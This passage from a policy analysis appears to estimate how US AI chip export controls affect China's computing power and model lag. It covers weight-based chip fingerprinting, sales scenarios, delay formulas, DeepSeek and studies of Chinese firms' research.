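Before training, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers, which a generator produces from a single starting number called a seed. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, divides this work among the chip's processing units, and the number of units determines where each value goes. For example, if 48 units shared the work, the first would fill positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 shared it, the first would fill positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200,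 have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text. DePue worked out both the seed and the layout from these unchanged weights by searching about six trillion combinations.

DePue found Blackwell layouts in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. He then repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the result was reversed. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows in Moonshot's Kimi K3. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every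 time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting values, but weaker evidence about which chips trained the models, because a developer could prepare a model on one machine and train it on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke the rules. Chinese companies could have rented the chips abroad. A specially configured AMD chip can also produce the same layouts. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but could only call it very unlikely for the other five models. The method does not work on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

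Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the results, but that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. It also reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies still show traces of Hopper chips.

*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that DePue's group also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3. The researchers say they are not confident in these numbers, which rest on assumptions about training time and efficiency. But 12,000 Blackwells are only 30,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of China's estimated total. Even if the true number were five times higher, it would be smaller than the error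 in any national count. A supplier that watches only the national total can therefore miss a transfer big enough to train several of the rival's best models.

### Three cases

The worked example projects China's computing power one year ahead, starting from the Institute for Progress' figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. That figure includes one million in rented capacity, which the example holds constant. The example adds 400,000 for domestic output and 500,000 for smuggling, close to the 2025 rate, and does not subtract chips that wear out. With no licensed sales, China ends the year with 5.5 million.

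The second case uses actual sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Epoch AI's tables include cases of 5,600 H100s worth $140 million and 10,000 worth $250 million, or $25,000 each before any black-market mark-up. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s. The H200 is better than the H100 and probably costs more, in which case the number would be lower. Nvidia's licences also covered the H20, which gives much less computing power for the money. China had earlier paid almost $18 billion for H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $2.4 billion would buy only 29,000 H100-equivalents.

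The third case is the one the Council on Foreign Relations analysed, in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in a year.

| Case | Added by licensed sales (H100-equivalents) | China's total after one year | Increase over no sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0 | 5.5 million | none |
| Sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 29,000 to 96,000 | 5.53 to 5.6 million | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| Three million H200s | 3 million | 8.5 million | 55% |

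Three million H200s would lower the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at the end of the year from 7 to about 4.5, or from 16 to about 10, depending on the starting estimate. The actual sales barely change the ratio in either case. Phillips-Robins cites an Institute for Progress estimate that unrestricted sales of more than two million chips would cut the ratio from over 10 to between 1.2 and 5. The 5 is easy to reproduce, because two million H200s would have doubled the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025, halving a ratio of 10. The 1.2 must depend on much larger purchases or a different way of counting.

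The council describes the same three million chips as a boost of at least two to three years, because China could not make that much computing power in a single year until 2028 or 2029. This estimate and the 55% figure can both be true, because the council compared a year's imports with a year's domestic production and left out smuggled and rented chips. The yearly comparison better shows how far China depends on imports, while the comparison with the stock better shows what its developers could do with the chips.

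The number of chips sold affects the result most. In the three-million case, the starting stock and the amount of smuggling and renting that the sales replace matter most after that. With ChinaTalk's 2.8 million as the starting stock and low figures for domestic output and smuggling, the increase rises to about 95%. If the H200s replaced all of that year's smuggling and all rented capacity, it would drop to 27%. In the second case, no reasonable price changes the result much. Epoch AI's range for past smuggling alone spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times the quarter's licensed sales.

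A sale also adds no computing power until the chips reach a data centre. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Chinese regulators had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited by The Indian Express. At $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion, so most of them cannot have come from that quarter's sales. If Beijing approved them all, China's total would rise by 11%, several times the effect of the recorded sales.

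The rule on renting could matter more than either. If it holds the capacity Chinese companies rent at one million H100-equivalents, instead of the 2.8 million that the Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027, it will deny them 1.8 million, nearly 20 times the highest estimate of the quarter's licensed sales. That assumes full enforcement and no substitutes, so the real effect will be smaller. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said after the rule came out that it "sets everyone back in China".

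## Converting computing power into months of delay

Refusing to sell chips is meant to buy time, so the count of chips has to become a number of months. The simplest conversion assumes that a model's capability depends only on the computation used to train it, and that training runs grow at the same rate in both countries:

delay in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

Here *R* is the supplier's computing power divided by the rival's, *g* is the factor by which frontier training runs grow each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is the time the supplier took to multiply its computing power by *R*, which is how long ago it had as much as the rival has now. If *R* is 10 and *g* is 5, the delay is 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

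The value of 5 for *g* is an assumption. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a doubling time of 6 to 10 months, which puts *g* between 4 and 2.3 and lengthens the same delay to between 20 and 33 months. When the frontier moves faster, a given gap in chips delays the rival by fewer months, though each of those months contains more progress.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a sale that adds a given percentage to the rival's computing power shortens the delay by the same amount whether the starting ratio is 7 or 16. With *g* at 5, doubling that power shortens the delay by about five months. Three million H200s would raise China's total by 55% and shorten the delay by a little over three months. The 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong would shorten it by about three weeks, and the licensed sales in the quarter ending 25 October shorten it by one to four days.

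### How far behind Chinese models are

Test results for actual models provide a check on these estimates. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data through December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, also evaluates Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, according to its parent institute, NIST. That November CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months.

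CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. A model's chance of success depends on *θ* − *δ* and is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then looked for the American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's. It was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

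DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about which tests to use. On a mathematics competition, V4 scored 97% and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and a test hardly distinguishes between models once most of them score near 100%. CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, so it has some interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and Epoch AI's average is similar.

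Later in the year, the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025. On cyber tasks, such as exploiting flaws in a web browser, it matched an American model from February.

Two other common figures measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index to estimate a lag of four months, up from the three months measured in October 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

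| Evaluator | Comparison | Measured lag | Computing gap that would produce it if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | 2.6 times |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months | 2.9 times |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, mid-2026 | 6 months; 4 on cyber tasks | 2.2 times; 1.7 times |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 1.7 times |
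| UK AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 1.7 to 2.6 times |

The lag between open and closed models can change without any change in the lag between China and the United States, though people often quote the first as if it were the second. The two are close at present because the best open models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google have also released open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best ones closed. If an American company published the weights of its strongest model, the open-closed lag would vanish, but China would be no further along in making its own models.

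Even the same index can give different lags. Edwards and Emberson report a gap of 8 points as well as their four-month lag. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The lag can be as short as four months because the frontier advances in jumps, so an open model can match a recent closed model and still be many points behind the newest one.

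A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release will nearly always be short, which also explains some of the more dramatic headlines. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its win over the best American models in a test of web-page coding. Kimi ranked third in the world that month on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A joint test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also placed Kimi well below the newest American models on cyber tasks.

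Percentages are even easier to misread, because they compare test scores and don't measure a lag in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put China 3% behind in October 2026, after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a public set of tests and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A few weeks later, the best Chinese model had 47 points on Artificial Analysis' index and the best American one had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which accounts for some of the difference.

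### Why the lag is shorter than the formula gives

With *g* at 5, the estimated computing gap of seven to 16 times should put China 15 to 21 months behind. The measured lag is about half as long or less. Individual models fit the formula no better. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 about 16 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. A gap of that size should produce a 20-month lag. But Kimi came out in November 2025, less than seven months after OpenAI's o3, which had scored slightly higher.

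Better algorithms probably explain much of the difference. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 21 × 10²⁴ calculations. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of that and scored 11 points higher. In two years, then, the computation needed for a given score fell at least sixfold, or about 2.5 times a year. A rival that comes later trains with these better methods and needs less computation than the supplier did to reach the same capability. The formula can take this into account if both countries' methods improve at the same rate, *a*:

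delay in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g* × *a*)

With *a* at 2.5, a tenfold computing gap means a delay of 11 months instead of 17. A sevenfold gap means a delay of nine months, which is close to what CAISI measured, and a 16-fold gap means 13. One pair of models is weak evidence for a growth rate, but the correction shows that a short delay does not prove that chips are unimportant.

Chinese developers also learn from the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's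 performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* cites one unnamed source for an estimate from inside DeepSeek that China's lag of three to six months would grow to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely. If that is right, distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months, as much as roughly doubling their computing power would.

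Some of the remaining difference comes from chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls, smuggled in or rented abroad. The national estimates include these chips, at least roughly, but a formula based on legal imports and domestic production would miss them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for Kimi K3.

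Companies also spread their computing power over many uses. At 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, about 4,000 H100s could do the calculations needed to train Kimi K2 Thinking in a month. China had hundreds of times as many. American companies have far more chips, but they use them to serve hundreds of millions of people, run experiments and train their next model. If one country has ten times as much computing power as another, its largest training run therefore need not be ten times as large.

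### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, has become the standard example for both sides. Its V3 model of December 2024 and R1 model of January 2025 relied on Nvidia's H800 chip (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and the US did not ban its sale to China until October 2023. The hedge fund had also bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the first controls.

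According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 trained for 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, at an estimated rental cost of $5.6 million. To save computation, DeepSeek designed the model to send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, so that it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights. Much of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which also saves computation. Engineers scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data crossed the slow links, which reduced the handicap that the American rules had created.

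R1, built on V3, works through a problem step by step before it answers. On Epoch AI's index it scored about three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. The $5.6 million that many people compared with the billions American companies were spending covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and experiments, and the rental price leaves out the cost of owning a data centre and paying staff.

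Critics see R1 as proof that the chip controls failed. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls set China back only briefly and pushed it into an all-out effort to do without foreign technology. It presents R1 as a sign that Chinese engineers can find workarounds that are nearly as good. Supporters quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. They add that DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more chips.

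R1 is weak evidence that a strict ban would fail, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. It is better evidence that engineers can reduce the effect of a particular restriction. Liang had an interest in getting more chips, but he gained little by admitting publicly that he was short of them, and DeepSeek's later record fits his complaint. V4 Pro appeared 15 months after R1 and was, by CAISI's measure, eight months behind. V4.1 Flash did better on the public tests that Bloomberg Intelligence used, and the firm's analyst Robert Lea took this as a sign that American restrictions may be losing their effect. But the traces of Blackwell chips in V4 Flash, described in the previous section, suggest that DeepSeek had not relied only on permitted hardware.

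### Did the controls encourage efficient and open models?

CSIS's claim that pressure breeds innovation is hard to test with a single company. Jin and colleagues looked for a wider pattern on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, copies that developers make to use or change a project, in the five weeks before and the five weeks after each of four American measures. Three were export controls, from October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The fourth was the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidises American chip-making.

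After these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers in China and by 0.012 among those in the United States. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with unrelated ones to account for general changes in activity on the site. The difference was largest around the export controls. They also found that China's output of research papers on saving computation, such as by compressing models or running them on phones, grew relative to America's after 2022.

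The study is suggestive, but its measurements are rough. It infers a developer's country from the hour of the day, so a programmer in Europe or India could count as Chinese. DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 controls, well inside the window, and that alone could have produced a burst of copying in China. The comparison of papers counts contributions, so it partly reflects the growth of Chinese AI research. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Forks also measure interest in open models, which can rise without Chinese developers getting closer to the frontier.

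Still, such an effect would matter to a supplier, because volunteers improve open models after release. The study found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals of similar size. If the controls did push Chinese companies towards open models, those companies got some unpaid help in making up for scarce chips.

### China without the controls

Measuring how much the controls slowed China requires knowing how its AI industry would have developed without them. No similar country escaped the controls and could serve as a comparison. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rules and changed the demand for chips everywhere, so comparing China before and after 2022 mixes the effects of the controls with those of the change in demand. The rules also changed almost every year, and restricted chips kept reaching China throughout. Even with free trade, Chinese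 companies would have had less capital than American ones and would have competed with them for a limited supply of chips.

The record of lags is also inconclusive, because the controls may have slowed China even if its lag stayed at seven months. American models without the reasoning methods introduced in September 2024 improved by about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier has since risen by 14 a year. A seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points at the old pace and equals about 8 now. China therefore had to improve much faster to stay seven months behind, and it might have caught up further with more chips.

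If Chinese companies would have had twice as much computing power without the controls, the delay is roughly three to five months, depending on which of the two versions of the formula is used. If they would have had four times as much, it is roughly seven to ten months. Any efficiency gains that the controls prompted would shorten the delay. A delay of several months by 2026 therefore seems plausible, but one of several years does not. This estimate is for the leaky controls of those years, and strict ones might have caused a longer delay.

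The November 2026 rule on rented chips may provide a better test, because it suddenly cut off a large source of computing power. If the rule holds rented capacity at one million H100-equivalents instead of the forecast 2.8 million, China's projected total for 2027 falls from 8.8 million to 7 million, which delays the country as a whole by one to two months under both versions of the formula. The effect on the companies that build the best models can be much more severe than this national average suggests. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the interval could reach 12 months or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. According to The Business Times, which carried the Reuters report, Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, and the capacity available in China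 could not make up the shortfall.

Moonshot's expectation is still untested. The sources are anonymous, Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe, and some foreign data centres may yet get licences. American companies have also tightened their defences against distillation, which had already helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If Kimi K4 arrives in mid-2027, as the same person predicted, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from chips.

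### Training models and running them

The formula covers only training, but a chip shortage may now limit China's use of its models more than its ability to train them. A single training run uses a small share of the country's chips, while each additional user requires more computing power. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that shortages also leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to experiment with new ideas, which makes it harder for those companies to recruit Chinese scientists working in the United States.

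But the distinction between training and use is becoming less clear. After the first stage of training, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust its weights according to the results. The model has to generate a huge number of answers, much as it does for customers. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that this later stage will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024, while the first stage falls from 67% to 7%. A country short of chips for running models is therefore also short of chips for improving them.

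No published figures show how Chinese companies divide their chips between training and running models, so it is uncertain which shortage is worse. Moonshot's account suggests it is training, at least for a company that depends on foreign data centres. For China as a whole, the shortage of chips for running models is probably worse. Efficient models ease that shortage somewhat. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, but the saving was never more than 53%, which is small compared with a sevenfold gap in computing power.

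Measuring a gap in computing power in months of delay captures its effect on training better than its effect on use. If models are equally efficient, a country with a seventh of another's computing power can run only about a seventh as many copies, even if its best model is just half a year behind. The ratio of computing power is therefore the better measure for a supplier worried about how widely a rival's companies or armed forces can use AI. The lag in months is more useful for judging how long the supplier's own developers can spend on testing before the rival catches up.

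## Predicting whether the rival will build its own chips faster

The estimates so far assume that Chinese factories will produce the same number of chips whether or not Washington allows sales. Advocates of sales disagree, arguing that a ban gives Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, so China will stop needing American chips sooner. If they are right, refusing to sell will delay Chinese developers by a few months but leave the supplier with a stronger competitor later.

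### The substitution argument

These extra customers bring Huawei revenue, and their complaints help it improve its next chip. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that software makes the switch to Huawei hard to reverse. Most developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, while Huawei's chips need a different set called CANN. A company that has paid to rewrite its programs for CANN has little reason to pay again to switch back. ITIF wants to keep China "on the hook" while Chinese companies still prefer American chips.

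Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, attribute much the same reasoning to Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and to David Sacks. Both wanted to sell China chips two generations behind the newest, which would earn money and keep Chinese developers on American software. According to Technopolis News, Huang told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extends the argument to other countries. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and if its AI chips become nearly as good as American ones, buyers there may choose Huawei for their data centres too.

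Opponents reply that Beijing decided to build its own chips long before Washington restricted chip exports. The Chinese government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), eight years before the first controls on AI chips. On this view, Beijing will support its factories whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there, and will admit foreign chips only to fill gaps. But Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer who opposes wider controls, writes in CSIS's *Export Controls* that the controls led China to speed up an effort already under way.

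A ban also gives Chinese firms only part of the business that American firms lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), another ITIF publication, models a complete break in semiconductor trade with China. In the model, American firms lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while mainland Chinese firms gain $9 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms each gain more than Chinese firms do. The Chinese share would be larger for AI chips, because American rules also restrict what TSMC can make for Chinese customers. Still, the model suggests how much the phrase "handing over the market" can exaggerate Chinese firms' gains.

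Washington has cut off and restored China's access to American chips several times, which allows a rough test. If the substitution argument is right, China's effort to make its own chips should speed up when access closes and slow down when it reopens. If Beijing is pursuing its own chips regardless of US policy, an offer of American chips should have little effect on that effort.

### Huawei after 2019

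In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) describes how Huawei lost Google's services and the newest chips from TSMC and Samsung. Huawei wrote its own operating system, but its share of the phone market shrank.

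If the substitution argument is right, research should surge after such a shock, but Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the listing (about 12% a year) than before it (about 19%). *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that this spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. Research took up an unusually large share of revenue from 2021, partly because revenue had fallen. Huawei showed determination by protecting its research while its income shrank. The totals don't show whether it moved money from other projects into chips.

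The cut-off also did not quickly make Huawei self-sufficient. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei got much of the silicon for its AI chips from TSMC, through the illegal orders described earlier. It built up its own supply even though Nvidia was legally selling weaker chips in China for most of that time.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025, Washington stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the government promised to license sales again. Brookings argued in August that selling China capable chips would weaken its incentive to develop its own.

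Beijing acted as though its incentive to build its own chips was as strong as before. In July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let outsiders monitor or disable the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In September, according to ITIF, the government banned Chinese firms from buying any Nvidia products.

ITIF concludes that the American ban had been giving Beijing exactly what it wanted. But the episode fits the opposing view at least as well. A government that forbids its companies to buy available chips has put domestic production ahead of getting more chips, and Nvidia cannot take customers from Huawei if they aren't allowed to buy Nvidia's chips.

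This may be a poor test of whether access slows self-sufficiency, because Washington had just shown that it could stop sales without warning. Wang and Delach describe how Chinese commentators still cite the H20 as a reason to avoid American chips. Chinese companies had already spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which suggests that they buy heavily while access seems stable. An offer that follows a sudden ban may therefore slow self-sufficiency less than uninterrupted sales would have.

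### The H200 in 2026

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a larger offer than the H20, because the H200 is far more powerful. American officials seem to have concluded that sales could slow China's push for independence while Nvidia's newer chips stayed out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But Xiang Ligang, a prominent Chinese technology commentator, expected Beijing to allow perhaps "a tiny amount of imports" and ruled out large-scale purchases, as Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* reports.

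Chinese companies were eager to buy, as advocates of sales had hoped. By the end of December 2025 they had ordered more than two million H200s, at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Officials were more cautious, and the planning commission and the industry ministry called in the large technology companies to ask how many chips they needed. According to Geopolitechs, the conditions under discussion were that purchases be a temporary remedy for the shortage of training chips and not undermine self-sufficiency, and a company's quota might depend on how many domestic chips it used. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes a proposal to bundle each H200 purchase with a set ratio of domestic chips.

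In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told companies to halt their orders, according to CSIS. Beijing later relaxed these restrictions, but it gave its instructions privately, and reports differ on how many chips it would allow. Wang and Delach write that it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that the companies had not yet placed the orders. In July, officials were reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for running models.

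By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 held up in Hong Kong. Both numbers come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, although the State Department had delayed licences early in the year by pressing for tighter conditions. Both governments therefore limited sales, but the chips in Hong Kong were stuck there because Beijing had not approved their import.

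On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed Hopper chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* recounts that the announcement came a day after the new American rule on overseas data centres and a week after Nvidia removed Huang, the loudest advocate of exports to China. Nvidia may also have had little reason to send more chips when so many were held up in Hong Kong. Because any of these could explain the halt, it is poor evidence of what Chinese companies wanted.

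Prices are better evidence. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card, for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia warned that it might fill only 5% to 10% of such requests. The companies wanted the cards mainly for running models, work that Beijing hoped to reserve for Chinese chips.

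Xiang's prediction proved more accurate than Washington's. The substitution argument is right that the companies would buy American chips in huge numbers if they could, but it omits Beijing's ability to use import limits to decide how much competition Huawei faces.

### The debate inside China

Supporters of buying the H200 based their case on the chip shortage. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told the magazine Caixin that domestic chips only matched the H20, and that companies would probably train on both Chinese and American hardware. He dismissed the fear of being locked into Nvidia's software, saying that China had once imported all its computers and now made its own.

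Opponents feared dependence. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening could not undo the distrust that erratic American policy had created. An interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers. Hu Xijin, a well-known media figure, called the H200 decision a "strategy in plain sight" to weaken China's motivation to develop its own semiconductors.

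Hu and Huang both expect American chips to slow the Chinese industry, and Beijing limits imports partly for that reason. This makes it hard for the United States to keep China dependent on its chips as a deliberate strategy, because the more openly American officials say that sales will hold back Huawei, the more reason Chinese officials have to refuse the chips. Wang and Delach report that Beijing has been treating the H200 cautiously while subsidising its own chip industry with as much as $70 billion.

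Some people in the industry doubted that imports would do much harm to Chinese chipmakers. One consultant told Caixin that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million AI chips, while Cambricon, a domestic maker, had shipped only 70,000 to 80,000 in 2025 and expected to ship about 150,000 the next year. Huawei shipped far more, but mostly to a market that the government had created by promoting domestic technology. With so much unmet demand, the consultant thought Chinese makers had ample room to grow even if Nvidia's H200 was imported. He thought the danger was deeper reliance on Nvidia's software in the longer term.

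If he is right, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Xiang disputed the shortage, saying that some Chinese data centres were underused. Given the prices in late 2026, it is hard to believe that the chips leading developers want were underused.

### How controls changed Chinese firms' research

Economists have measured how Chinese firms responded to earlier American restrictions. A ban on a product cuts off the firms that imported it and brings new customers to domestic firms that make a substitute, and the two groups can respond differently. For AI chips, Alibaba is an example of the first group and Huawei of the second.

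*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to this situation. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the shortfall. The affected firms then spent more on research and applied for more patents, including on subjects unrelated to the restricted goods. Their domestic suppliers applied for more than four times as many patents related to the restricted goods.

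That last increase is small in absolute terms, at 0.07 extra patents a year for each supplier, which implies a rise from about two patents per hundred firms to nine. Liu and colleagues had to infer who supplied whom from tax records that begin in 2014, after the period they studied. When they matched similar firms one to one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not.

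By contrast, Cao and colleagues, writing for the World Bank, found that firms on the Entity List applied for fewer patents than similar unlisted ones. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in listed firms' research spending, although firms under the strictest restrictions received more government subsidies. Listed firms' assets fell, so their "R&D intensity", the ratio of research spending to assets, could rise without any extra research. Hayakawa and Yang say this explains why some other studies report a rise. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) measured finances and found that listed firms shrank a great deal but, on average, stayed in business.

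| Study | Restriction and data | Effect on firms that lost access | Effect on domestic suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on dual-use goods; 10,382 importers and 1,998 suppliers, 2000 to 2013 | Research spending up 49.1%; patent applications up 41.3% | Patents related to the restricted goods up 361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List; 182 listed firms in a sample of about 28,000 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality | Modest rise in technology fields that supply the listed firms' fields |
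| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List; manufacturing and IT firms, 2015 to 2022 | No significant change in research spending; assets down | Not reported |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List; public and private firms, 2012 to 2024 | Revenue down 58%; employment down 33%; assets down 36% | Not reported |

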